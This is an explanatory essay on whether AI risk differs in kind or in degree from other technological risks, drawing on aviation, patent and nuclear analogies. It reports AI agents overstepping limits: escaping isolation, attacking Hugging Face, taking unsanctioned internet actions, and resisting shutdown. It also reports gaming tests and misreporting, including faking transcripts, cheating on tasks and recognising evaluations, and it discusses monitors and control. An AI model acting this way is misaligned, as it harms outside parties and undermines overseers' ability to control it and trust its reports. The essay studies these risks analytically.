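# Whether AI risk differs in kind or only in degree from other technological risks

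## What "different in kind" can mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harms ranging from fraud and faulty products to the death of much of humanity. People working in AI governance have long disagreed about whether these risks are new in kind or are larger and faster versions of risks that societies already manage. Some researchers hold that AI systems can fail in ways no earlier machine could, that they undermine the assumptions behind safety work, or that the possible losses are too large for ordinary methods of managing risk. Others would handle AI much as societies handled electricity, a position that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "normal technology".

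If AI risk differs from other technological risks only in degree, governments can tighten the rules they already have for medicines, aircraft or software. If it differs in kind, tighter versions of those rules would miss the main danger, and governments would need other tools and perhaps other institutions. But the phrase "different in kind" has no fixed meaning, and two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether its risk is of a new kind. Patent judges, reactor physicists and scholars of internet law have all had to distinguish differences in kind from differences in degree, and their answers help to clarify the phrase.

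### Hazard, risk and risk regime

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a petrol tank, a virus or a valve that sticks. Its risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In ordinary speech "risk" can mean either, and Hansson (2004) found in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that technical writers also use the word both for the cause of an unwanted event, which is the hazard, and for the statistical expectation value of such events, which is a measure of the risk. The difference matters because a hazard can be new while its risk is ordinary. A chemist who makes a new solvent has created a new hazard, but the existing rules on solvents will usually be enough to manage it.

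The expectation value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the probability of the event times some measure of its severity, often the number of people killed. Where several outcomes are possible, the products add up:

R = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and Lᵢ is the loss if it happens. A plant with one chance in 100 each year of an accident that kills two people, and one chance in 10,000 of an accident that kills 500, has a risk of 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 expected deaths a year. The planners of the Dutch Delta Works, a flood-protection programme, used a definition of this sort in the 1950s, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted it in 1975.

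This formula puts every risk on a single scale, so their values of R can differ only in degree. A claim that risks differ in kind must therefore rest on something other than the value of R: how the harm comes about, whether anybody can know the probabilities, what the loss would do to the people who suffer it, or what people must do to reduce R.

The idea of a risk regime captures this last consideration. A risk regime is the set of rules, institutions and methods a society uses to keep one class of hazards within limits it accepts. Aircraft certification is a good everyday example because its workings are public and its numbers are explicit. A manufacturer lists the ways a system on the aircraft can fail, judges how bad each failure would be, estimates how often it would happen, and shows that worse failures are rarer. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation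 Administration, described the aim as a logical inverse relationship between probability and severity. Manufacturers could support their estimates with service data from similar systems that the agency had already approved.

This regime's settings are its numerical limits. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training firm, gives the scale that European certifiers use. A failure condition is "probable" if it occurs more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, "remote" down to about once in 10 million, "extremely remote" down to about once in a billion, and "extremely improbable" below that. A failure that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely has to be extremely improbable.

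That one-in-a-billion figure derives from the accident record of the 1970s. Vertical's *Understanding Aircraft System Safety Assessments*, a trade magazine article, explains that aviation worldwide then had roughly four accidents per million flight hours. If a tenth of them came from aircraft systems, that made four per ten million hours, and regulators who wanted an improvement set the target at less than one per ten million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could bring it down. *AMJ 25.1309*, a European advisory text, divides the target equally among those conditions, which leaves each with one chance in a billion per hour. Both the tenth and the hundred are round numbers. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, the limit for each would be one in ten billion, and engineers would go on listing, estimating and comparing as before. A difference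 in degree is one that a risk regime can handle in this way, through stricter limits, more inspections or more paperwork.

Some aviation risks also can't be assigned a probability. Escape slides and emergency lighting matter only in an evacuation, and evacuations happen for too many reasons for anyone to estimate how likely they are. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular that replaced the 1988 one, the FAA acknowledges that it has not been able to define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show compliance in the usual way. It exempts this equipment from the probability rule and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The circumstances of single brake failures are also too varied for a structured estimate, so a separate rule requires that such a failure at most double the aircraft's stopping distance. In both cases, a stricter probability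 limit would not have helped, and the FAA changed how it manages the risk. In this sense, a risk differs in kind when it requires a different method of management.

A difference in kind can be small and undramatic, as with escape slides, and it may have nothing to do with how bad the harm is. Whether a risk differs in kind also depends on how broadly one defines "method". An engineer filling in a table of failure probabilities needs an entirely different method for evacuation equipment, but for the head of the FAA it is one more item that the same agency certifies under a neighbouring rule. Someone who says that AI needs a new method has to specify which method fails, and at what level.

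### The purpose of the classification

Any two risks differ in some respect, so a claim that they differ in kind makes sense only relative to a purpose. An insurer who pays for a burned house can correctly treat petrol fires and wood fires as the same kind of event, while a firefighter correctly treats them as different kinds because water spreads burning petrol. When nobody states the purpose, people tend to repeat their arguments without settling the question.

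US patent law uses this distinction to decide real cases. An inventor cannot patent a change that would have been obvious to a skilled worker in the field, and adjusting the temperature or concentration in a known process normally counts as obvious. But in *In re Aller* (1955), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals wrote, in wording that courts still use, that such a change may earn a patent if it produces a new and unexpected result "different in kind and not merely in degree" from what was known before.

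The applicants in that case made phenol, an industrial chemical, by treating an organic peroxide with sulphuric acid. Two German chemists had published the same process in 1944, using 10% acid at 100°C and obtaining 75% of the theoretical yield. The applicants used 25 to 70% acid at 40 to 80°C and obtained 83.7% to 100%. The court ruled against them because it saw no "critical" range, the patent lawyer's term for temperatures or acid strengths at which the results change abruptly. As far as the evidence showed, intermediate conditions would have given intermediate yields.

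The applicants also offered an affidavit as evidence that, with phenol at 19 cents a pound, their process would make money and the German one would not. That difference matters greatly to a factory owner, but it did not persuade the judges. Their purpose was to reward invention, and even a great improvement earns no patent if a skilled worker could have reached it by routine experiment. "Kind or degree" was therefore a question of whether the trade's ordinary method would have produced the improvement anyway. In risk management, the corresponding question is whether the regime's ordinary method can still do its job.

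Later cases clarified the distinction without quite settling it. In *Galderma v. Tolmar* the appeal court considered a drug at 0.3%, where 0.1% was the usual strength, and Willamette University (2013) reports that the judges saw only a difference in degree in the results of tripling the concentration. Two years later the same court upheld patents on Lumigan, an eye drop. Foley & Lardner's *Lumigan Patents Upheld by Unexpected Results* (2015) quotes the court's reasoning that the new formulation was effective and safe, whereas the earlier drug had side effects that led many patients to stop treatment. The court described the result by its consequence for patients, and on that description it was a difference in kind, though describing it as less redness of the eye would make it sound like a difference in degree.

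Whether a difference counts as one of kind therefore depends largely on how it is described, and some judges have concluded that the distinction is of little use. The patent examiners' manual, reproduced in BlueIron IP's *§716.02 Allegations of Unexpected Results*, cites conflicting decisions. In 1974 a court held that an improvement in quantity could be marked enough to count as one of kind. In 2023 another court reserved "kind" for a new property unlike the known one, and found a predictable result of surprising size less persuasive. In 1992 the patent office's own appeal board wrote that the contrast had "very little meaning in a relevant legal sense". Patent specialists have a single purpose, written evidence and decades of practice, yet they still disagree about whether size alone can make a difference in kind. The debate about AI has neither a single purpose nor written evidence, so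 it is unlikely to have settled the question.

### How a difference in degree can become one in kind

Physics has a clear case in which size does make a kind. In a nuclear chain reaction a neutron splits an atom, the split releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a reaction starts with N neutrons, after n generations there are

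N × kⁿ

neutrons. Suppose that in one assembly of fuel k is 0.99, and in another, with slightly more material or a slightly different shape, it is 1.01. The two factors differ by about 2%. Over many generations the neutron population changes as follows, as a multiple of the number at the start.

| Generations | k = 0.99 | k = 1.00 | k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.70 |
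| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1 | 21,000 |

After ten generations an observer would struggle to tell the assemblies apart. After a thousand, one reaction has died out and the other has grown about 21,000-fold.

The change at k = 1 matters more than the growth itself. Below that value, the neutrons of all generations add up to a finite total, N / (1 − k), where N is the number at the start. This is about 33 neutrons for each starting neutron at k = 0.97, and 100 at k = 0.99. Moving from 0.97 to 0.99 therefore triples the total, and a safety engineer can respond with more shielding or a weaker neutron source. An equal step from 0.99 to 1.01 removes the limit on the total, and the reaction grows until something brings k down. Shielding cannot do that, however thick it is, so the second step forces the engineer to change methods and use a control that can act on the reaction in time while it runs, such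 as rods that absorb neutrons.

Reactor physicists call the state at k = 1 "critical", and patent courts use the same word for certain ranges. In both cases, a difference in kind is marked by a threshold at which the response to a further small change alters abruptly. A risk can grow without crossing such a threshold. For example, a dam twice as high as any before it is more dangerous, but its builders respond with more concrete and better surveys. Anyone who argues that AI risk differs in kind because it is so large therefore has to say where the threshold lies and what changes there. It is also a mistake to conclude that AI development can produce nothing new because each step is small, as the table above shows.

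### Exceptionalism

Lawyers call the claim that a technology needs its own treatment "exceptionalism", and they debated at length whether the internet was exceptional before they asked the same about machines. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the legal scholar Ryan Calo distinguished weak, moderate and strong forms of exceptionalism in order to place robots among them.

A technology is exceptional in the weak sense if legislators think it needs new laws. Calo noted that robots had already met this standard, since dozens of US states had passed laws specific to them. The standard is so low that it excludes almost nothing. Strong exceptionalism is the position of the early internet theorists who held that the network was a separate sovereign beyond the reach of any existing legal system. Maritime law is one of the few precedents for so distinct a body of rules, and few technologies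 could ever be exceptional in this strong sense. Judge Frank Easterbrook took the opposite view, that a course on internet law made no more sense than one on the law of the horse.

Calo proposes a moderate view between these. A technology is exceptional, on this view, when its arrival in the mainstream "requires a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve society's existing balance of values or, where necessary, replace it. One small amendment would not be enough, but the rule of law need not break down.

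Every claim about kinds needs a purpose, and the clause about values supplies it. The legal scholar John Danaher illustrates this with bullying in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Laws against harassment express the judgment that nobody deserves repeated intimidation. They date from a time when bullies had to turn up in person or write letters, but online a bully can be anonymous, persistent and far away. If the old law no longer protects people online, it has to change to uphold the same value. A risk regime is similar. Society tries to hold constant the limits of harm it accepts, and the question is how much of the regime has to change to do that.

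Calo gives three earlier technologies that plausibly pass his test. The railways arguably drove the rapid spread of negligence as a measure of liability, though courts did not invent it for them. The need to distribute smallpox vaccine helped build the modern administrative state. Radio led to the Federal Radio Commission, the forerunner of the Federal Communications Commission. These examples suggest that a technology can be exceptional without being unprecedented, and societies coped with all three. A person could therefore consider AI exceptional in Calo's sense and still expect society to adjust to it about as well as it did to radio.

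Calo describes these recalibrations of law only as "perceived as necessary". The creation of a commission shows that legislators thought they needed one, but not that the old arrangements would have failed without it. The moderate definition depends on whether they would have failed, because it uses the word "requires". For the same reason, a new AI agency would not prove that the risk was new in kind.

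Calo also counts the internet's ability to connect people cheaply at any distance among its basic novelties. He considers this difference "largely quantitative", since people could already converse by post and telephone, only more slowly and in smaller numbers. Courts still had trouble with it. A US court could hear a case against an outsider only if the outsider had deliberately done business in its state, and this rule worked tolerably while reaching customers elsewhere took some effort. Once a website in California was visible in Pennsylvania by default, judges had to work out afresh what counted as doing business there. A change in degree was enough to disrupt the rule, because it had relied on the effort and expense of reaching people in other states.

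### Three candidate criteria

People who hold that AI risk is different in kind rely on one or more of three criteria. For each, the question is whether it requires a new way of managing risk or only adjustments to existing methods.

One criterion is whether a technology can fail in a new way. When a brake fails, a line has burst or a mechanic has made a mistake. On this view, an advanced AI system could do harm while every part works, because it pursues an aim its makers did not intend. The most serious version is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their intentions. But a new way of failing is not enough by itself to make a risk different in kind. Fatigue cracks in pressurised cabins surprised aircraft designers in the 1950s, and the industry dealt with them through more tests and inspections. Defenders of this criterion must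 therefore show that the usual work of finding faults and making them rare does not carry over to a system that may act against the people who test it.

Another criterion is whether a technology breaks the assumptions of risk management. Aircraft certification works because engineers can list most of the ways a system fails, past service is a guide to future service, parts behave in flight much as they did on the test bench, and after a crash there are investigators and time to fix the problem before the next one. Proponents of this criterion argue that AI breaks several of these assumptions at once. Their argument would hold even if AI failed in familiar ways, as long as nobody could estimate how often. But the escape slides show that one failed assumption is not enough to establish a difference in kind, because the FAA found a substitute and kept the same regime. The question for AI is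 whether substitutes exist and, if so, whether they amount to a new method.

Another possible criterion is scale alone, which the patent judges could not agree on. On this view, AI may fail in familiar ways, and the usual assumptions may hold for most of its harms, but the size of the worst outcome makes its risk different in kind. AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The threshold, the counterpart of k = 1, would be ruin, a loss after which there is no further chance to learn or recover. Sceptics can answer that a larger loss only calls for a smaller permitted probability, which is a difference in degree. If one in a billion is right for an airliner, something far stricter could be right for a catastrophe that kills everyone. This answer holds as long as somebody can show that a system meets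 the stricter figure. But aviation derived its figure from a record of accidents that the industry survived, and no such record can exist for extinction.

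## The view that AI fails in a new way

On 26 November 2025, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons questioned Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded to help make powerful AI beneficial. One member asked what was different this time, recalling that scientists had once predicted death for anyone who travelled in a car at 100 km an hour and that many people had expected the internet to end work. Bourgon agreed that many who warned about earlier technologies had been wrong, but said some had been right, as with nuclear weapons, which governments treat very differently from the internet. According to the official transcript, the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), he said that a system that does the sort of thinking people do, and so could "automate the process of automation", is "different in kind".

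Past machines took over particular tasks, and people still had to invent the next machine. Bourgon's claim is about a system that could also do the inventing. He distinguishes it from the AI now in use, much of which he would regulate like any other new technology. But he wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the cleverest people at every mental task. If companies build it with anything like current methods, he expects people to lose control of it and probably die out. His colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

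The lawyer Antoine Guilmain, who testified beside Bourgon, would rather adapt existing laws case by case. He gave the example of a gym owner in a small Quebec town who wants AI to give members feedback on their movements. Under EU rules, he said, the owner would need compliance assessments, records and human oversight. He also said he could not define superintelligence, and he questioned a moratorium on something nobody can define. The two witnesses contradicted each other less than it seems, because Guilmain was classifying AI to decide what a gym owner should have to do, while Bourgon was classifying it to decide whether anyone should build a particular machine.

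People who hold this view point to self-improvement, but they also argue that AI systems can work around their safeguards and that training gives the systems abilities their developers did not plan. Each of these claims has precedents outside AI, and the case for a new way of failing depends on how closely those precedents resemble what is claimed about AI.

### Working around safeguards

In this argument, a system pursues a goal if it keeps adjusting its actions until it reaches a particular result. A chess program does this, whether or not it wants to win. Bourgon told the committee that developers train AI by trial and error and have no reliable way to choose the goals it ends up with. Whatever the goal is, a system has to stay switched on and keep that goal in order to reach it, and more resources usually help. This gives systems with quite different goals the same incentives, which researchers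 call convergent instrumental incentives. A capable system will therefore search for a way past any rule or barrier that stands between it and the result.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a similar point in a newspaper interview that a member read out to the committee. He said that a model that has to finish a task without human help can treat its own shutdown as an obstacle. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has found early evidence of models resisting shutdown in experiments.

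A worn brake line does not respond to the mechanic who inspects it. A system that searches will end up at whatever weak point the inspector left, and this changes the arithmetic of backup systems. Suppose each of two barriers gives way once in 1,000 trials. If breakdowns are random and independent, both fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 trials. An attacker who keeps trying, and who holds his position after passing the first barrier, needs on average 1,000 attempts for that one and another 1,000 for the next, or 2,000 in all. The chance that at least one of n attempts on a barrier succeeds is

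1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for a single attempt. With p at one in 1,000, this is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. An extra barrier helps far less against such an attacker than against random breakdowns.

Bank managers have always had to guard against people who adapt to safeguards, since burglars study locks. They also employ people who could rob the bank from inside, so they limit each clerk's access, split important tasks between two people, keep records and report theft to the police. A system that responds to its safeguards is therefore new to an engineer who certifies brakes but familiar to a head of security. An AI system differs from a dishonest clerk because the threat of prison does not deter it and it could be copied a thousand times overnight. But developers can read much of the reasoning that a model writes down as it works,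 which no bank can do with its staff.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented example of such behaviour dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that take many actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Each task, part of a set called ExploitGym, required an agent to retrieve a hidden string from a program by using one specified weakness. Many of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

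OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart from one another and off the internet. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others in a shared software store, and then a way out to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, reconstructing what followed. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, running commands on its servers and obtaining credentials and some private data.

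Agents attacked Hugging Face to help them pass the exercises. They had already worked out the hidden strings by a shortcut, but after reading the paper on ExploitGym they inferred that the scoring program would reject an answer reached that way. They attacked mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

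The agents' reaction to this imaginary check closely matches the proposed mechanism. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to defeat it. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read showed interest in altering those transcripts, and about 7% faked entries in them, though every fake the investigators found was a small trial. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about misleading the scoring program, never people. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined in. One hesitated over attacking an outside company until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and a few refused and left.

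So agents do take harmful action against real companies that nobody authorised, in pursuit of a result their developers did set. But the record suggests that people failed to contain them mostly for ordinary reasons. One OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know what these signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI had also run the tests without the protections it gives its public products. When it later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's standard set-up, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results come from the company itself,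 which had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some attempts, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further at a conference in November 2026. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* he says that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". Agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Staff began to stop the runs after an alert on 19 July, and neither OpenAI nor the investigators have described any resistance. If loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the systems, this incident does not qualify. OpenAI did, however, go eleven days without realising that it had anything to stop, even though Hugging Face had publicly disclosed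 the intrusion on 16 July. The September 2026 report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI sets a lower bar, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Russell has a case under that definition because it requires control to be reliable.

### The British test and later incidents

Less than two weeks after the attack, the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. In 10 of its 122 runs of a cyber security evaluation, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the runs took place on simulated corporate networks between 25 and 28 July and involved seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6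 Sol took the other two.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the testers had given the agents a hacking task and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, although the runs had been going on for up to four days. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never meant. The comparison fits most of the summer's cases, in which the trouble came from how agents carried out a task and not from any aim of their own.

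In several other incidents, the models had no barrier to get past. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking by their models during tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference that staff had not configured the isolation as intended, and Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports his claim that his team fixed the fault the same day. Lahav has an interest in calling the problem simple, but if he is right, these cases show only what agents do when they are not properly isolated. One Anthropic model deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Another read a stranger's personal information after trying and failing to abort.

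OpenAI's disclosures continued through the autumn. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure policy in September. The same month, AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported unexpected contacts with several government sites. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) covered an October batch that included two incidents OpenAI rated critical and had found only months after they happened. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

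Most of these cases arose in testing or research, but by late November there were also complaints about products on sale. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's assistant, Muse, had read an employee's private Signal messages. Meta called this incident isolated and blamed several of the reported actions on hallucination, in which models make things up. The article also cites NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, as counting 31 attempts in five days by two of xAI's agents to get into staff accounts. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts reached any data.

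It is hard to infer a trend from these incidents. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, against an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. But more people now use agents, and companies disclose more, so the counts would have risen even if each agent had behaved no worse. The mechanism may not matter much to a court. A dozen US states are suing OpenAI, and Schneier, asked who should answer for an agent's actions, compared the agent to a dog that bites, whose owner is responsible whatever the dog intended.

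### Models that recognise tests

A system that works around safeguards might also work around the tests meant to reveal this, if it can tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work.

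These figures are for 2025 models and measure how well a model can answer when asked. They don't measure how often a model raises the question unprompted or what it then does. Bourgon told the committee that some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. *Топ-5 киберугроз*, a survey of cyber threats in the Russian magazine Эксперт, cites the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, as saying that such models may behave differently when tested. The article also reports METR's finding, on review, that at least 16% of the passing solutions to its longest tasks were cheating. METR also found that in 25 of 44 cases where an agent had done something its user did not want, the agent had both exceeded its authority and concealed the fact.

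In July, agents that had recognised they were in a test and had read the paper about it cheated on a scale they might never have tried on a normal job. The usual fear is the reverse, that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. In both cases, behaviour in the test is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, which is a problem for any certification method that relies on tests.

Cars have also behaved differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so there were people to question and code to read. A language model's ability to recognize tests comes instead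 from its general ability to understand text, so a developer cannot remove it as a car maker can remove a piece of software. Those who see AI as an ordinary technology reply that deception is still an engineering problem, and they can cite the Volkswagen case, in which road measurements exposed the cheating.

### Abilities nobody planned

A programmer can in principle understand every line of conventional software, but developers of modern AI train a large neural network on enormous amounts of data and then have to find out what it has learned. Bourgon describes such systems as "grown". The July incident supplied examples. OpenAI thinks that its agents learned to seek one another out because it had trained them to work in teams in other settings. Over one training run, it saw unauthorised messages and complex cheating become more frequent, and the training rewarded some of the cheating. It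 also suspects, though it is not sure, that the email scripts of November may have come from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, in which case a safety measure produced the hazard.

Unplanned effects alone are nothing new. Every drug has them, and regulators deal with them by testing on a few people first, then on more, and by watching for side effects after the drug goes on sale. Bacteria are a closer parallel because they also adapt to the treatment. When a patient takes an antibiotic, resistant bacteria survive and multiply without any plan, much as training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If one bacterium in a million resists one drug and one in a million resists another, only one in a trillion resists both. Doctors therefore give tuberculosis patients several drugs together, since bacteria can overcome drugs given one at a time. A security engineer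 would similarly try to ensure that an attacker who gets past one barrier gains nothing lasting. OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board in early July, but the agents had another by 8 July.

Unlike bacteria, which vary at random, AI agents can find a new approach by reading a manual. Researchers have already built an experimental AI "worm" that copies itself across a network, and when one copy fails to infect a difficult machine, others try different reasoning. Clark suggests that people may one day have to release their own agents to defend computers as white blood cells defend the body, which would be an unfamiliar way to run computer security.

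The sociologist Charles Perrow had already claimed to have found a new way of failing in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some accidents have no single cause worth blaming. They happen in systems that combine complexity, where parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or follow, with tight coupling, where one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control panel light suggested it had closed, which misled operators into cutting back the cooling water the reactor needed. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices add new interactions and so new ways to fail.

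Much of the Hugging Face incident fits this description. A software store had internet access for one limited purpose, some exercises had no solution, models had learned to cooperate elsewhere, and monitors covered other work. None of these would have done much harm alone. But in Perrow's accidents, nothing looks for the dangerous combination. When the operators at Three Mile Island finally closed off the leak, the faulty valve did not create another one. Perrow's theory explains why OpenAI did not see the path in advance, but not why closing one path led to the discovery of another.

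Perrow thought societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because no management could make them safe enough. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley answered by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews run complex and tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. They found that the crews trained constantly, used overlapping checks and gave junior staff the authority to halt work. OpenAI's reforms resemble these practices. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

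### Systems that build their successors

The incidents provide the least evidence about Bourgon's own mechanism. AI research is mental work, so a system good enough at mental work could do AI research, and its successor would do it better. Clark, whose company builds AI systems, urges people to plan for AI that may eventually build itself.

Tools have always helped to make better tools, and computers have designed computer chips for decades. How much this speeds things up depends on the share of the work that still waits for people. If machines do a fraction f of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

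1 / (1 − f)

This gives a speedup of 10 when machines do 90% of the work and 100 when they do 99%. Like the neutron total below the critical point, the speedup stays finite until f reaches 1, where it no longer has a limit. So the claim of a difference in kind depends on automating the last few per cent of the work. Until then, automation speeds up research by a definite factor, and people still set the pace. The formula also overstates the case for a difference in kind, because experiments need computing time however good the researcher is, and fully automating the thinking would not remove that limit.

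The failure would come from flaws that pass unnoticed from one generation of AI systems to the next, not from speed itself. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture that this can happen with compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code for a machine. A compiler can carry a hidden fault that it inserts into every later version of itself, and nobody who reads the source code will find it. Programmers later found that they could test for such a fault by building the compiler a second time with an independent compiler and comparing the results.

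The investigation at OpenAI ran into a mild form of this difficulty. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and could not read them all. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, but the investigators had no independent reader of similar speed. Wijk and colleagues caught errors in the model's analysis, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

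### Old mechanisms in a new combination

The combination of these mechanisms may thus be unmanageable even though each one has a precedent that somebody found a way to manage. US patent law has had to decide when a combination of known parts counts as something new. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court held that a combination of familiar parts is probably obvious if it yields only predictable results.

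By that standard, speed, persistence and skill at hacking do not make AI agents a new kind of hazard, since a large team of human attackers has all of them. A lack of independence between agents is a better candidate, because the managers of all the older hazards relied on independence in some form. Two barriers multiply protection only if one attempt cannot defeat both in turn. Tuberculosis drugs work together because resistance to one does not bring resistance to the other, and a second compiler is useful only if it does not share the first one's fault. Banks split a task between two clerks because two people rarely have the same motive to steal at the same time. Copies of one model have the same training and the same weaknesses, and in July most of those that met on the message board adopted one another's goals. Ten copies that watch one another may therefore offer little more protection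 than one.

The evidence for this is real but limited. It comes mainly from one research model that OpenAI never intended to release, running under reduced safeguards, and even there some agents refused to take part. Developers can also look for independent checks, such as monitors built on a different model or hardware limits that no agent can change. If these checks hold up against more capable systems, agents will be a difficult case for the existing security field. Bourgon's argument concerns the point when AI systems also build the checks on themselves.

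## The view that AI breaks the assumptions of risk management

Even if every accident AI causes has a familiar mechanism, its risk could still differ in kind, because managing a risk takes more than knowing how a technology fails. Risk managers also count past accidents, test products before sale, learn from mistakes, contain damage, find someone to pay for it and revise outdated rules. Each of these practices depends on an assumption about the technology, and on this view advanced AI makes most of those assumptions false at once.

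Andrew Reddie and two colleagues make this claim under the heading "This risk is different" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a booklet for US policymakers that the Federation of American Scientists published in May 2026. They argue that AI has a huge range of uses and many private makers, that its abilities often grow faster than the evidence about its effects, that tests often miss how it performs in high-stakes settings, and that it cuts across the sectors by which governments organise their agencies. They say little there about what happens inside a model. Most of the measures they recommend already exist in other fields, such as incident reports, better testing and stricter rules for the most capable systems. Whether such measures can work for a different kind of risk depends on which assumptions AI breaks and whether people have managed other risks without those assumptions.

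### Six assumptions

Life insurers can set prices because they have generations of death records and assume that past cases give the probabilities of future ones. According to the actuary Fackler, insurers often start without such a record, but years later, once many people hold the policy, they have enough claims to calculate the premium easily. AI developers replace their models every few months, so claims against one model may be a poor guide to claims against the next. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further and argues that for some AI systems both the harms and their likelihood are unknown, so "risk" is the wrong word. Fry criticizes the European Union's AI Act for sorting uses of AI into tiers from "unacceptable" to "minimal" risk without making clear how anybody worked out the probabilities. But legislators can ban a practice without knowing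 a probability, much as the FAA prescribes design features for escape slides, so the tiers may be a reasonable substitute for the missing numbers.

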